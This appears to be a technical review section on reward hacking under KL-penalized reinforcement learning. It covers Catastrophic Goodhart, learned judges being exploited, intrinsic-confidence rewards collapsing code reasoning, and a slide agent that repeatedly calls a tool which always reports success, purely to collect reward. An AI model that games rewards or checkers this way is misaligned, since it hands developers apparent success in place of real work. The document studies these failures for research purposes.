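Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy close to the reference can still do a lot of harm, contrary to what the early-stopping view assumes. They write the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and ask how often the reference produces responses with very large errors. The error is heavy-tailed under the reference if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

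Their proof is constructive. Take all the responses whose error exceeds some large t, and raise their total probability to c/t. The average error goes up by at least roughly c, because each of these responses contributes at least t. The cost in divergence is about

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(error > t) )

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy produces a response with an error above t once in 100 times, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it produces one once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. In both cases the proxy reward rises by at least 10, but the true value hardly moves because almost every response is unchanged. The proxy gain can be made arbitrarily large by increasing c, and for any c, a large enough t brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

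If the probability of an error larger than t falls as e⁻ᵗ, the same construction requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, reducing β makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit.

Both conditions matter. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but they occur only on responses of middling quality. The responses with the highest proxy scores are then mostly middling ones with large positive errors, so selecting them doesn't raise the true value in the limit. They think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

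Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found scores that looked roughly normally distributed. A search for adversarial text found a response with a somewhat higher score, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and less than 0.03 units of reward. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

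A reward between 0 and 1 rules out the unlimited gain, because its errors can't be large, but it still allows ordinary exploitation. If one in a million of the reference's responses uses a trick that the checker wrongly accepts, a policy that uses the trick half the time has a divergence of about 6.2 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is only 0.006, while the trick can add up to 0.5 to the average reward.

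### Experiments that vary β with an imperfect judge

Recent experiments with learned rewards mostly agree with Gao and colleagues' results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge that doesn't reason before scoring, and measured true quality with a larger reasoning model. The policies exploited the judge to a similar degree with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

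*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β for a 1-billion-parameter summarization model. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but limited what it could learn. The paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, achieved the highest true reward. The paper's explanation is that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not control the direction.

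Resetting the reference may help more than lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with keeping the original reference and lowering β to match. Lowering β gave a higher true reward than a fixed β, but resetting the reference did better still. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, as calculated earlier, so the difference must come from how training approaches it. The paper suggests that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

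### Rewards based on the model's own confidence

Running tests on code can be impractical or impossible, so some methods instead reward a model for being confident in its own output, a proxy that is easy to exploit. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems with four such rewards. "Self-certainty" measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, two others reward low entropy, and "probability disparity" measures the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens.

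All four rewards helped at first and then failed. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and most of the reasoning had disappeared. Jin and colleagues then tried a KL penalty with β = 0.005. The table shows results from the end of each run, with accuracy measured on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

| Reward | Accuracy, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0.005 | Length, β = 0 | Length, β = 0.005 |
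|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% | 13.0% | 607 | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 13.9% | 12.7% | 8,100 | 1,038 |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9% | 14.2% | 8,000 | 1,170 |
| Probability disparity | 13.3% | 14.1% | 8,180 | 1,170 |

Every penalized run had peaked at 15 percent or higher before declining, so the penalty didn't prevent the collapse. Jin and colleagues conclude that it slowed the decline with self-certainty and helped with the last two rewards. This may overstate the penalty's effect, because the self-certainty figures compare step 80 with the penalty to step 200 without it. The very long responses in the other unpenalized runs come from steps 150 to 170, and the penalized lengths look much like the unpenalized ones at step 100. The benchmark has 279 problems, so differences of less than a point could easily be chance.

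The penalty's weakness isn't surprising, because these methods rescale the rewards within each group, so even tiny differences in confidence produce advantages of around one. When a token has become ten times as likely as under the reference, a β of 0.005 changes its advantage by only 0.012. Unlike the correctness of an answer, confidence can also almost always increase a little more.

### Whether results from mathematics carry over

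As a control, Jin and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, again with no penalty, and changed only the reward, which now came from real tests. Responses stayed above 5,000 tokens and accuracy reached 15.4 percent. Setting β = 0, which had worked on checkable mathematics, therefore also worked on code with tests but failed on code without them.

Learned rewards also remain a problem in long training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for counseling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. They kept the reward model and had another language model read the policy's responses during training and write new penalties for any exploits it found. This let them train for longer and improved the final results.

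A reward computed by a program can be a poor proxy too. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slides with a set of tools. One tool only reviewed the slides, always reported success and gave a reward of 0.01 per call. Trained at β = 0, the agent ended up calling that tool repeatedly, for a total reward of 0.35. The paper lists the missing KL penalty as one of three causes but has no run with a penalty. As a rough estimate, if the starting model chose that tool a tenth of the time, a policy that always chose it for 35 calls would diverge from the starting model by about 81 nats. The penalty would be 0.08 at β = 0.001 and 0.81 at β = 0.01, so only the larger coefficient would have outweighed the 0.35 reward. Removing the reward for calling the tool would have been a simpler fix.

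A checker that accepts both honest solutions and exploits gives them equal rewards. The optimal policy therefore keeps them in the same proportions as the reference policy, just as it does with two honest solutions. If one in twenty of the reference policy's accepted responses is an exploit, the same is true of the optimal policy at any positive β. In practice, training can produce a larger or smaller share of exploits, because one network answers every prompt and what it learns on some prompts affects its answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found both outcomes. With plain gradient descent, the share of exploits was 5 percent in one setup and 100 percent in another, where accuracy fell to zero.

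In a setup where training had reduced exploits on its own, raising β to 0.3 returned them to their share in the reference model and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Some of that loss probably came from ordinary wrong answers, which keep a noticeable probability even at the optimum when β is this large. So the penalty is a better defense when the starting model rarely exploits the checker, which a developer can measure before training.
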